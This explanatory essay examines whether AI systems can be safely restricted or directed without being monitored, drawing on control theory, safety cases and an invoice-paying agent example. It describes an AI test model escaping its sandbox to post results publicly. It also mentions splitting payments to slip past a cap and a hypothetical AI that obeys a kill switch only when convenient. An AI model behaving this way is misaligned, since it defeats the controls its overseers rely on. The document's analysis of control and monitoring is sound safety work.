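# Can an AI system be safely restricted or directed without monitoring it?

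## What restricting, directing and monitoring an AI system mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that only answers questions can do harm through what people do with its answers, while one that acts, by running code, sending messages or moving money, can do harm directly. The people responsible for such a system have two broad ways to keep it safe. They can restrict it, which prevents it from taking some actions, or direct it, which steers it towards goals they have chosen, and many do some of both. They may also monitor it, which means watching what it does, and people disagree about how far safety depends on that.

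*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists obstacles to monitoring that include the money and computing power it requires, the difficulty of hiring people who can do the work, and the risk to users' privacy. It also reports that the people who build, run and study AI systems agree that the systems need monitoring after release. Yet engineers leave plenty of other machinery unmonitored. For example, nobody supervises a car's fuel injection stroke by stroke, because it runs too fast, and few would call that reckless. Whether anyone could safely leave an AI system alone in the same way depends first on what "restrict", "direct" and "monitor" mean, and then on the system.

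### An agent that pays invoices

A company might, for example, have its supplier invoices paid by an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps on its own instead of giving a single answer. The agent pays about 1,000 invoices a day, averaging €150 each. It can pay only suppliers on an approved list, and it can spend at most €500 per payment and €200,000 per day.

The list and the two caps restrict the agent, provided they sit in payment software that the agent cannot alter. A request to pay a stranger, or to pay €600 to a known supplier, fails whatever the agent's reasons for making it. The mechanism that blocks these requests is a guard, which checks each attempted action against a rule and blocks any that break it. If the company had only written "never pay more than €500" into the agent's instructions, the limit would be a form of direction, since an agent that misread or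 ignored it could still pay more.

Directing the agent means influencing which of the allowed payments it makes. Influences include the instruction to pay genuine invoices once, in full and on time, the model's training, and corrections from the accounts department. The list of approved suppliers and the caps don't determine which allowed payments the agent makes. They would let it pay a €300 invoice from an approved supplier for goods that never arrived, or pay a genuine invoice twice.

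Monitoring would add information. A person or program could compare payments with delivery notes, notice that one supplier's bills have doubled since the spring, read the agent's written reasoning, or spot a new name on the list of payees. To stop a payment, someone would still have to freeze the agent, cancel the transfer or change the instructions.

### Four activities that come apart

Restriction limits the actions a system can take, whatever it tries to do. Direction influences which of the remaining actions it takes, through instructions, training or correction. Monitoring gathers information about a system's actions, internal states or effects while the system is in use. It does not include stopping, correcting or redirecting the running system, which is intervention.

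Rao and colleagues define monitoring about as widely, as any type of measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, uses the term more narrowly, for a second program that compares the AI system's output with a set of expectations and flags any output that doesn't meet them. One example is a system that recommends treatments. Its developers may have trained it on data from several hospitals, but the hospital that uses it has its own protocols, and people would have to write those into the monitor. Monitoring in this sense is "a technical operation devoid of assigning value", because someone outside it has already decided what counts as a fault.

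Restriction, direction, monitoring and intervention can each happen without the other three. A computer with no network connection cannot send an email, even if nobody has told it not to and nobody is watching. A chatbot with open weights, which anyone can download and run, can be directed without the other three. Its developer has trained it to decline certain requests, but as Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, the developer generally has no oversight of the copies that others run, and those others can undo the training with more training. A speedometer monitors a car's speed but does not slow the car. A timer that switches off a server every midnight intervenes without checking what the server is doing.

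Direction, restriction, monitoring and intervention all appear in an episode described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During an internal test, staff directed a model built for long autonomous work to post its results only to the workplace chat service Slack. The direction failed because the benchmark came with its own instructions to post results on a public site, and the model followed those instead. The restriction was a sandbox, a closed computing environment that blocks outside access, but after an hour the model found a hole in it and posted its results publicly. The company learned of this and other failures because it was monitoring this early use, and it intervened by pausing access to the model. Before restoring access, it added a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single steps and can also pause a session, so the same software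 now both monitors and intervenes. The account is the company's own, but it shows why the four terms should be kept separate, since the direction and the restriction failed in different ways and the company found out through monitoring.

OpenAI made a similar division in August 2026, when it wrote about strengthening its "monitoring, alignment, and containment safeguards". Containment is another word for restriction, and alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what people intend, is a kind of direction.

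### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood found that writers on management and on AI use the words "control" and "oversight" inconsistently, with some treating them as synonyms. They propose distinguishing the two by timing and level. Control acts before or during operation, through technical or operational means, to prevent failures. Oversight works after the fact, or through policy and governance, to detect failures, repair the damage, or give people a reason to prevent the next one.

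Manheim and Homewood use a fuel injector as an example of control without human oversight, because its designers define the limits in advance and program them in. A bank that discovers a fraudulent transfer and then reverses it has exercised oversight without control. Reports of accidents and near misses don't reverse what happened, but they are useful because other people learn from them. Medical infusion pumps have both control, through a programmed range of doses, and oversight, by staff who monitor the pump. A text adventure game such as AI Dungeon arguably needs neither beyond the safeguards already in the models it runs on, though Manheim and Homewood warn that developers can too easily call a product harmless.

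Control in this sense includes both restriction and direction, since Manheim and Homewood count sandboxes and rule-based limits as well as the training that leads a chatbot to decline a request. Monitoring can be part of either control or oversight. A clerk who approves the invoice agent's payments before the bank releases them is taking part in control, while the same clerk reading the bank statement the next morning is doing oversight. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weak points, happens before release, yet Manheim and Homewood class it as oversight because it only finds faults, and fixing them requires control. They also concede that the classification can depend on what one counts as part of the system. An inspector at the end of a production line, for example, could be counted as part of the process or as an outside check on it. They leave that choice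 to management and ask that someone state plainly how the supervision works.

The EU's AI Act uses "oversight" more broadly than Manheim and Homewood do. Its rule on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026, covers the period when a high-risk system is in use. The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to monitor its operation, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Manheim and Homewood would call much of this control. Their narrower term is more useful for asking what monitoring contributes, because oversight under the Act already includes monitoring.

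"Control" also has a wider sense, the ability to bring about chosen outcomes reliably. Engineers distinguish two kinds. Open-loop control follows a plan without observing the system's state, as a sprinkler on a timer does, while closed-loop control adjusts to what it observes, as a thermostat does. People disagree about whether the open-loop kind counts as control of an AI system or whether control has to include monitoring.

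### What to monitor, when, and who does it

Monitoring can cover an AI system's actions, such as the payments it made or the commands it ran, and their effects in the world, such as whether the right supplier received the money. It can also cover the system's internal states, which for a language model means the numerical activity inside the network, along with any reasoning it writes out before acting. Finally, people can monitor the restriction itself without looking at the AI system. For example, an engineer could test every week whether the payment software still refuses a €600 payment and learn nothing about what the agent had been doing.

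Rao and colleagues sort monitoring by purpose instead. Their six categories cover whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure keeps running, whether people can understand its output and find it good, whether it withstands attack and misuse, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects human flourishing on a large scale. A company with an invoice agent would care most about function, security and compliance, and could reasonably leave it to others to monitor effects on flourishing.

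The timing of monitoring varies just as much. Continuous monitoring follows everything as it happens. An audit checks a sample of past actions, say forty payments drawn at random each Friday. An investigation may begin only after the event, for example when a supplier complains. Practitioners are unsure of these boundaries. One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" and another asked how monitoring differs from an audit. The difference matters for an invoice agent because continuous monitoring gives someone the chance to stop a bad payment, while an audit can only find it later.

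The observer may be a person, a program or an outside body. People bring judgement, but they are slow, and Manheim and Homewood mention that too many alerts tire them. Software keeps up with the system, but according to Onnes it flags only departures from expectations that someone has given it. Outside evaluators add independence, though one workshop participant complained that their evaluations are often one-off.

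### Three meanings of "without monitoring"

Someone who proposes to run an AI system without monitoring may be proposing any of three quite different things.

On the strictest reading, the phrase means that no person or software observes anything, before or after release. The company installs the invoice agent untested and never looks at it. It relies only on limits that need no information about what the agent does, such as never having given it access to the payroll account. Even the daily cap may not qualify, because to enforce €200,000 a day, the payment software has to keep a running total of what the agent has paid, which is information about its actions. The cap on single payments is harder to classify, since the guard must read each request but need not keep a record of it.

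Perhaps more often, people use "without monitoring" to mean that no person watches the system, though software may still log, count, compare and block. The caps fit this meaning, as would a program that checked every invoice against a delivery note. If the system were high-risk, this arrangement would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which calls for people who can monitor the system and intervene.

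The phrase can also mean that observation stops once the system goes into use. Before then, the company can observe the agent in any way it likes, such as by running it for months on old invoices, studying its reasoning, and hiring people to try forged bills on it. Afterwards, it relies on what it learned. The caps can stay if a guard's reading of each request does not count as observation, and in ordinary speech it probably does not. Onnes considers a related choice and prefers flagging unwanted output as it appears to working out in advance every unwanted thing a system could do, because flagging spares people from checking every possible input and because some systems go on learning after release. Rao and colleagues add that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and that the same input can produce different behaviour on different occasions.

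Whether an AI system can be safely restricted or directed without monitoring depends on what counts as monitoring. The same agent might be safe enough when only software monitors it and unsafe when nothing does. Testing also involves observation, so a company can have a long record of an agent's good behaviour in tests only if it was willing to observe the agent beforehand.

### Safety cases

Anyone who wants to leave monitoring out should give the people at risk a reason. Safety engineers have a standard form for such reasons called the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for the invoice agent therefore would not show whether the same model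 could safely run a warehouse.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the form to advanced AI. Their concern is catastrophe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and they would have the developer show that its probability over a stated period lies below some threshold, for example 0.1%. They distinguish four kinds of argument:

- An inability argument claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed.
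- A control argument claims that the system could not cause the harm given the measures around it, and monitoring may be one of those measures.
- A trustworthiness argument claims that the system could cause the harm but reliably will not.
- A deference argument relies on AI advisers, at least as credible as human decision-makers, who judge the system to be safe.

To make an inability argument for the invoice agent, developers would have to show that it could not defraud the company even with unrestricted access to the company's bank account. This is a capability limit, which concerns what the system is able to do, as opposed to what it is permitted or inclined to do, and Clymer and colleagues explicitly imagine the system on unmonitored servers. A control argument would rest on the list of payees and the caps. "Control" is narrower here than in Manheim and Homewood's usage, since training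 an agent to be honest would support a trustworthiness argument instead. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to start with inability arguments and move through the other types as systems grow more powerful, reaching deference last.

Feakins and colleagues object that work of this kind concentrates on the decision to release a system. In the industries that invented the safety case, the document accompanies a system from design to retirement. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout the process, and testing is one step among many. The objection applies most strongly to a company that would test its agent thoroughly and then stop monitoring it, because an argument finished at release doesn't account for anything that happens later. Clymer and colleagues, however, recommend that auditors continuously investigate whether a safety case still holds and revoke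 the certification if they find evidence against it. Even a developer with a good inability argument would therefore still face some observation.

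## The case that control requires monitoring

Many people who write about AI safety hold that nobody can reliably bring about chosen outcomes without checking progress along the way. On their view, a company that stops monitoring its invoice agent has given up control of it, and if suppliers are still paid correctly, the company has been lucky. They are claiming that monitoring is necessary for control, which is stronger than saying it is prudent. Arguments from definitions give this claim little support. Engineering gives it better support, because engineers can calculate how much a controller can achieve without observing the system it controls.

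### Control as checking and correcting

Some writers define control to include monitoring. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the result of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed priorities for AI safety research. It defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop, so that the system behaves as desired. It includes monitoring because nobody in a young technical field can expect new systems always to behave as intended, so people have to find, understand and fix problems as they emerge.

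A definition cannot settle whether control requires monitoring, though. If "control" means monitoring plus intervention, then it requires monitoring by definition, and anyone who disagrees can use another word. Song and colleagues do not claim that their usage is better than other people's, and they do not follow it strictly. Their chapter on control also covers containment, and a sealed computing environment can contain a system without anyone monitoring it.

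Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, come closer to explaining why control requires monitoring. They study delegation, in which one agent, a person or a program, relies on another to do something. They treat control as checking whether the other agent's action has succeeded and dealing with any deviation. Its two functions are to prevent violations and mistakes ("pushing or influencing control") and to prevent failure or damage once a violation or mistake has occurred (correction or adjustment).

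Correction requires monitoring, because nobody can reverse a double payment without learning of it. Pushing may not require it, since an instruction to pay each invoice once influences the agent even if the company never checks what the agent does. But monitoring can itself push, because people who know that someone is checking on them may work more willingly or more carefully. Castelfranchi and Falcone note that it can also have the opposite effect, and that control makes the other agent more reliable in some circumstances and less reliable in others. They also think that control lets people delegate when trust in the other's willingness and competence would not be enough. A company might let an agent handle payments, even if it would never leave that agent unmonitored, because it expects to catch the mistakes.

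The argument from correction assumes that an AI system will make mistakes. If instructions and training prevented every deviation, there would be nothing to correct. The assumption is easy to grant for present AI systems, since OpenAI's test model posted its results on a public site against its instructions. People who expect a system not to fail will find the argument less compelling.

### What it takes to reach a goal

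Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about losing control of AI often don't explain what control is. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so humanity does not control the sunrise. Achieving a goal by luck does not count either, so someone who wins the lottery without cheating was not in control of winning.

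According to Chin and colleagues, a controller must meet four requirements. It must be able to set goals, and to replace goals that have failed or lost their point. It needs a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. It also needs enough capacity to counteract whatever gets in the way, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Finally, if it relies on other people or systems, their goals must align sufficiently with its own.

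One argument that control requires sensing starts with what it takes to reach a goal. Someone who wants to change the world must be able to act on it, and must choose actions by some logic, because actions chosen without any would probably not bring the goal closer. Choosing suitable actions requires data about the surroundings. The sensing, choosing and acting must also repeat, because surroundings rarely stay the same or change in a perfectly predictable way, so a plan worked out once, or repeated at fixed intervals, is often insufficient.

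This argument is persuasive for a heating system in a changeable climate. It is weaker for a goal whose obstacles are few and known beforehand, because data gathered in advance might be enough. The argument shows that a controller needs information, but it shows a need for new information only to the extent that the world is unpredictable.

In 1956, Ashby argued that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it meets, a requirement he called requisite variety. A disturbance is any condition that threatens to push a system out of its desired range. If six kinds of fault can occur in the invoice agent's payments and each needs its own remedy, an accounts department with three remedies will leave at least three kinds of fault uncorrected. Chin and colleagues give the example of a heater, which needs enough power for a blizzard as well as for a mild day and must also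 react in time. A thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would fail even with the most powerful boiler. A system also may not use all the capacity it has. If someone has set the boiler never to run at full power, the room may go cold in weather that the boiler could have handled.

Monitoring and a variety of responses depend on each other. Six remedies are no use to an accounts department that cannot tell the six faults apart, and telling them apart helps little if the department can only freeze the agent. Song and colleagues apply Ashby's law to human overseers. They take the law to mean that a controlling system must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls, and they infer that people's speed of thought and attention naturally limit what they could control. Their wording is broader than Ashby's point requires. A thermostat is far simpler than the weather,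 yet it can keep a room warm because it only has to counteract the weather's effect on the temperature. Still, an AI system that can go wrong in very many ways that matter will need an overseer with very many responses, and people may not manage that unaided.

Alignment matters whenever someone acts on another's behalf. In Chin and colleagues' running example, a delivery company sets routes, schedules and bonuses, and its drivers decide how to drive. The company stays in control of its deliveries as long as the drivers' goals fit its own where they affect those deliveries. It doesn't matter whether a driver also hopes to learn the guitar. Similarly, a shepherd can move a flock without controlling each sheep at every moment.

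A controller therefore does not have to sense everything. The delivery company has to know whether the parcels arrived, at least so that it can pay the bonus for them, but it does not have to watch how the driver steers. A company with an invoice agent might likewise control the payment of its bills by checking once a month that each supplier has received the right amount, without ever reading the agent's reasoning. Chin and colleagues go further and do not require people to control AI systems at all, only to keep control of the things they care about, such as the supply of food. Their account supports monitoring the goal, and monitoring the AI system only as far as the goal depends on it.

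### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers have come to a similar view by studying accidents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) takes a method that safety-critical industries have used for decades and applies it to AI. In STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a controller keeps a system within certain bounds, called safety constraints, and accidents can happen when that control fails. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the matching technique for finding hazards in advance.

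An analyst using STPA first identifies the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, which includes the controllers, the actuators they act through, the process they control and the sensors that report back. Next, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. A controller might fail to act when it should, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong moment, or act for too long or too short a time. With the button that freezes the invoice agent, for example, the accounts department might fail to press it during a fraud, press it on an ordinary day and leave suppliers unpaid, press it after the money has gone, or release it too soon. Finally, the analyst looks for the causes of each unsafe action.

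Bad feedback can cause all four. The department bases its actions on what it believes the agent is doing, and that belief depends on what the sensors report. If no sign of the fraud reaches the staff, they have no reason to press the button. A false alarm leads them to stop good payments, a slow report makes them late, and a report that the trouble is over when it isn't leads them to release the agent early. Barrett and colleagues stress that a loss can occur even when every component operates properly. They expect wrong timing and wrong duration to be especially hard to overcome with AI, because the system may work much faster than the people in charge of it.

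This analysis cannot serve as independent evidence that control requires monitoring, because the analyst starts by drawing a feedback loop. It is better evidence about where such loops fail, and bad feedback is only one of those places. In one example from Barrett and colleagues, an AI system has different goals from those its designers intended, and it complies with a kill switch only when compliance does not interfere with those goals. Better monitoring might reveal this to the operators, but it would not make the switch work. In another example, nobody has set adequate safety constraints, perhaps because AI has developed faster than regulation, so the people watching may not know which readings should worry them. The analysis also covers only a human controller and a single loop. It leaves out groups of interacting agents and systems that improve themselves, and Barrett and colleagues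 regard its use on AI of human level or beyond as an open question.

### A car on a hill

Monitoring a system is different from intervening in it. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and so never adjusts them. Frankfurt argues that the driver still guides the car, because the driver is prepared and able to intervene if necessary. A clerk who watches the invoice agent for a month and never has cause to freeze it controls the agent in much the same way.

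Now suppose that the driver falls asleep on a straight road, and the car follows the same path it would have followed anyway. Few people would say that the driver still controls it, even though the brakes still work, because the driver can no longer notice when to intervene. Frankfurt's example therefore supports the view that control requires monitoring, since a driver who never intervenes must still watch the road to be in control.

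The hand brake of the same car is a harder case for Chin and colleagues. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd mention the throttle and the hand brake as examples of open-loop control. A driver who parks on the hill, pulls the hand brake and goes to lunch has reliably brought about a chosen outcome with nobody watching the car. The driver may have looked at the slope first, and engineers tested the brake, but these observations came before the brake was in use, so they do not count as monitoring. Nor does the fact that hand brakes sometimes slip show that the driver lacked control, since cars with attentive drivers sometimes crash, and Chin and colleagues themselves deny that anyone ever has absolute control.

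A sprinkler on a timer can give a lawn twenty minutes of water a day without monitoring anything, but if the goal is moist soil, it will fail in any very wet or very dry week. So not all control requires monitoring. Whether it is needed depends on the goal, what might disturb it, and what the controller can do.

### What a controller can do without looking

Touchette and Lloyd made that dependence exact for one measure of success. They first proved the result in a short letter, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), and gave a second proof in the longer paper that mentions the hand brake.

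Their measure is the amount by which a controller reduces uncertainty about a system's state. Entropy expresses this uncertainty in bits. If X is the state and p(x) is the probability of each possible value x, the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, two tosses have 2 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. A controller that holds a room near 20°C lowers the temperature's entropy by limiting it to a few of the many values it might have taken.

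The controller has a number of possible actions, and C stands for the one it selects. The action takes the system from its initial state X to a final state X′, and the entropy that the controller has removed is H(X) − H(X′). An open-loop controller selects C without regard to X. A closed-loop controller takes a reading first, so that C depends on X. The information it has gathered is the mutual information,

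I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C),

where H(X|C) is the average uncertainty about the initial state that remains for someone who knows which action the controller selected. If the selection has nothing to do with the state, I(X;C) is zero. If it gives the state away completely, I(X;C) equals H(X).

The theorem is then

entropy removed by closed-loop control ≤ most entropy removable by open-loop control + I(X;C).

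In other words, each bit of information allows a controller to remove at most one bit more than it could have removed blind.

Once the controller has taken its reading and chosen an action, it applies that fixed action to a system whose state is still uncertain, just as an open-loop controller does. It can therefore reduce the remaining uncertainty by no more than the open-loop maximum. Averaged over all readings, the final uncertainty given the reading, H(X′|C), is at least H(X|C) minus that maximum. Without the reading, the final uncertainty H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C), so it has the same lower bound. Subtracting this bound from H(X) shows that the controller removes at most the information gathered, H(X) − H(X|C), plus the open-loop maximum.

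The theorem's open-loop maximum covers every possible starting distribution, not just the system's actual one. This matters because a measurement changes what the controller knows, and an action that would have done little to reduce the original uncertainty may work well on the uncertainty that remains.

### One bit, with and without a sensor

The smallest interesting system is a single bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and so has an entropy of 1 bit. The aim is to end with a 0. The controller can either keep the bit as it is or flip it.

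Without a sensor, the controller can keep the bit or flip it, and either way the bit stays evenly random. Choosing between the two at random does not help either, and Touchette and Lloyd prove that randomising never helps any open-loop (sensorless) controller. The most entropy the controller can remove without a sensor is therefore zero, so any improvement has to come from information. With a perfect sensor, it can keep every 0 and flip every 1, so the bit always ends as 0. The controller has then gathered 1 bit of information and removed 1 bit of entropy, the most that the theorem allows.

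If the sensor is instead wrong 10% of the time, the controller flips some 0s and keeps some 1s, so it ends with a 1 in a tenth of cases. The remaining entropy is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. The controller has therefore removed about 0.53 bits, the same amount of information that the sensor provided. By this measure, a sensor that is right 90% of the time gives little more than half the control of a perfect one.

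If the controller also has an action that sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before, it can remove the whole bit of entropy without a sensor.

| Actions available | Sensor | Information gathered | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or flip | None | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Keep or flip | Wrong 10% of the time | about 0.53 bits | about 0.53 bits |
| Keep or flip | Perfect | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Reset to 0 | None | 0 bits | 1 bit |

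Touchette and Lloyd point out that the controller needs information only because keeping and flipping never merge two states into one. A reset does merge them, just as a hand brake stops a car whichever of several speeds it was rolling at.

### Systems whose errors grow

Unlike the bit with a reset, some systems become less predictable whichever action the controller takes. Touchette and Lloyd study a system with a single number x between 0 and 1. At each step, the next value is r·x·(1 − x), and for suitable values of r the sequence is chaotic, so tiny differences between starting points soon become large. The controller can adjust r slightly, but no adjustment stops these errors from growing. The open-loop maximum is then below zero, so uncertainty about x grows whatever the controller does without observing it. To hold x in place, the controller must gather at least as much information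 at each step as is lost to the growth of errors.

In one simulation, Touchette and Lloyd set r to 3.7825 and let the number x swing freely. At step 50 they switched on a controller that measured x and adjusted r whenever x came close to a target of about 0.736, and x settled there. At step 150 they switched the controller off, and the swings returned at once. At this setting, small errors grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step, so to keep x within a narrow band, a controller has to measure it to within about two thirds of the band's width. Touchette and Lloyd repeated the simulation with about 10,000 trajectories. The controller came close to the theoretical limit when the sensor only rounded its readings, but fell well short when random noise disturbed them.

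The comparison with AI agents is loose, since nobody can describe such an agent's state with one number, but it suggests that continual monitoring is most needed for agents whose mistakes lead to further mistakes. The invoice agent's payments are mostly independent of one another, so an error on Monday need not cause more on Tuesday. If the agent also maintained the list of approved suppliers, a single false entry could lead to many bad payments, and checking a month late would leave far more to repair.

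### Narrowing and steering

As the one-bit system shows, a controller may not need to observe a system to reduce the set of states it can end up in, provided that the controller has an action that takes different states to the same state. It does need to observe the system to steer among the remaining states, because the right action differs from case to case and without observation the controller must act the same way in all of them.

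The company with the invoice agent uses both kinds of control. Its payment software refuses every payment to a stranger, so the outcome is the same whatever the agent requests, much as with a reset. The rival view is that limits of this kind can replace monitoring. Within the limits, the agent's decision on a €300 invoice may be right or wrong, and a reviewer can keep it or flip it. If the reviewer never looks at a delivery note, no fixed policy will correct the wrong decisions without also reversing right ones.

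The same comparison shows how monitoring can do harm. If the agent were wrong half the time, a reviewer who followed a monitor of 90% accuracy would cut the errors from a half to a tenth. But a usable agent is wrong far less often. Suppose that 10 of its 1,000 daily decisions are wrong and that the reviewer reverses everything the monitor flags. The monitor would typically catch 9 of the 10 bad decisions but also flag 99 of the 990 good ones, leaving the company with 100 wrong decisions instead of the 10 it would have had without the monitor. The theorem limits what a controller can achieve with a given amount of information, but it doesn't guarantee that the controller will use the information well. A wiser reviewer would look into the 108 flagged decisions before reversing any of them, which amounts to using a second, more accurate sensor on far fewer cases.

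### What entropy leaves out

A system can have low entropy and still be unsafe. If the sensor is always wrong, the controller flips every 0 and keeps every 1, so the bit always ends as a 1, the state the controller was meant to avoid. The bit's final entropy is zero, so this controller scores as highly under Touchette and Lloyd's formula as one with a perfect sensor. An invoice agent that sent every payment to the same fraudster would likewise be highly predictable and unsafe.

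Touchette and Lloyd write in their letter that control requires more than limiting entropy, although the ability to limit it is a prerequisite. In their longer paper, they accept that other purposes may call for other measures, such as the distance from a target. A company would care most about how bad each end state would be. Entropy doesn't measure this, so a bit of uncertainty about a spelling mistake counts as much as a bit of uncertainty about bankruptcy.

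The model also requires more knowledge of an AI system than anyone has: a complete list of its possible states, the probability of each, and the effect of every action on every state. No company could therefore calculate how many bits of monitoring its agent needs. The basic version has no memory, and Touchette and Lloyd leave learning and adaptation to later work. The reasoning behind the proof is more widely useful than the numbers. However one measures success, a controller that takes no readings cannot fit its actions to the system's current state.

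### Who does the sensing

This reasoning does not require the sensor to belong to an outside monitor. Touchette and Lloyd combine the sensor and the actuator in a single device for simplicity, and that device could be the AI system itself. The invoice agent can compare each bill with its delivery note before it pays. This closes the loop and provides the information that steering requires, without anyone at the company monitoring the agent. The delivery company already relies on such an arrangement when it leaves its drivers to watch the road.

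The need for sensing therefore doesn't yet show that people, or separate software, must monitor the AI system. But if the agent does all of the sensing, whether the control serves the company depends on the agent's aims. An agent that aims to pay the company's genuine bills will use the delivery notes to catch false ones, but an agent with other aims could use them to work out which false bills would pass. Chin and colleagues allow that an AI system may set goals as well as pursue them, if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. The accounts department might then have a working control loop that served someone or something other than the company.

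Chin and colleagues think an organisation has to revisit this after it delegates the work, because circumstances change and goals that used to be compatible may come to conflict, as when a closed road makes a driver's schedule impossible to keep. They therefore expect a higher-level control loop to keep checking whether the people and systems below it have drifted from its goals. In the invoice example, the agent examines every bill and the company runs a slower loop to check the agent, perhaps by sampling payments each week.

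People who think that control requires monitoring can fall back on this position, which is much easier to defend than the claim that every controller must watch whatever it controls. It allows for hand brakes and resets, and it lets an AI system do most of its own checking. It still depends on the possibility that the agent's aims might change, or that the company might have misjudged them at the start. Someone with strong enough grounds for ruling out both would not need the outer loop.

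## The case that limits fixed in advance can replace monitoring

Instead of checking on its agent, a company that cannot rule out a change in the agent's aims can set limits that hold whatever those aims are, and then leave it alone. People who favour this approach can accept that a controller cannot steer a system without readings from it, because they think safety often doesn't require steering. It may be enough that the system never enters certain states, and a limit built beforehand can ensure that, as a hand brake keeps a parked car from rolling.

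Manheim and Homewood argue that control requires either people who watch in real time or a prior definition of what the system may do. They say a prior definition can replace human oversight only if designers have formalised all the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits have to apply. Formalising something means describing it so exactly that a program can apply the description without human judgement. Their fuel injector meets this condition because it does so little that engineers can write down its limits for every situation it will face.

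The condition does not require a human observer, but it still requires sensors. Manheim and Homewood add that, according to early work in control theory, controlling a system depends on knowing it and getting enough feedback from it. An engine's electronics constantly take readings, so the fuel injector shows only that a machine can be controlled without people watching it, not that it can be controlled without any observation.

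The payment software around the invoice agent comes fairly close to meeting the condition, since it needs only the payee, the amount and the day's total. But covering "every scenario" is hard. If the software ignores currency, a request for £500 passes a €500 cap even though it is worth more. An agent can also get a €900 bill past the cap by splitting it into two payments of €450. Each gap is easy to close once somebody has thought of it, but a company that plans to stop monitoring has to think of them all beforehand.

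The scenarios can also change after the designers have finished. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that pulls over when something goes wrong and waits for instructions. The design assumes that somebody on board will notice. If the operator starts using the car for deliveries, there may be nobody on board, even though the car and its software haven't changed. Manheim and Homewood think it is impossible, with present methods, to design adequate limits where the context changes or the range of possible actions is open-ended. Autopilots and caged industrial robots work within strict limits, and people still monitor them continuously.

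### Removing the hazard

Safety engineers prefer fixed limits that exclude a hazard from a system to limits that control it. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) calls this exclusion inherently safe design. For example, the builders of a hydrogen airship could add equipment to stop the gas igniting, but they don't need that equipment if they use helium, which doesn't burn.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports how the international standards bodies ISO and IEC rank safety measures. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. The reasoning is that a property of the system itself will probably last, whereas even a well-designed guard can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow the information. The invoice agent has a measure at each level. It has never had access to the payroll account, a guard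 enforces the caps, and it has an instruction to pay each bill once, which works only if the agent follows it.

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* treats accidental patterns in the training data as the hazard, because a complex model may rely on them and then fail when the data changes. It proposes using models that people can interpret and leaving out features that don't cause the outcome. For example, if a model had learned to accept invoices with a well-printed logo, its developers could remove the logo from its input, and a forger would gain nothing by copying it. This safeguard is less complete than taking the hydrogen out of an airship, because the model can still go wrong in other ways.

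For an agent, the closest equivalent is to leave out a tool or a connection. An agent without an email tool can't send a confidential file by email, whatever it has learned. It is harder to remove an ability from the model itself, and harder to test whether the ability is gone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past industrial disasters, argues that designing hazards out gets too little attention in AI research and development.

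### Whether a guard is a monitor

A critic may object that restriction is itself a form of monitoring, since the payment software observes the agent by reading every request it makes. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) uses the term "execution monitoring" for any mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to break a rule. These mechanisms include firewalls and most of the protections in operating systems and hardware.

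Schneider separates execution monitoring from two other ways to enforce a rule. One is to analyse the program before it runs. If the analysis proves that the program never breaks the rule, nothing has to check it while it runs. With proof-carrying code, for instance, a program arrives with a proof, which the recipient's computer checks once before running the program. The other is to rewrite the program before it runs, inserting instructions that test each risky operation. A tool can use this method to keep a program from touching memory outside its own area.

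Rewriting a program builds the checks into it, but they still run at every risky step. Only analysis removes the need to observe the program while it runs, because someone has already examined it.

Schneider describes the rules that a guard enforces as small machines, which he calls security automata. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, as a precaution against leaks. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read", where it permits every action. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to "file read", where it permits everything except sending, and it never moves back. Applied to the invoice agent, a morning's work might go as follows:

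| Action the agent attempts | State before | Response | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a supplier to ask for an order number | No file read | Allow | No file read |
| Open a file of salaries | No file read | Allow | File read |
| Pay a €300 invoice | File read | Allow | File read |
| Email a supplier about a delivery date | File read | Halt | None |

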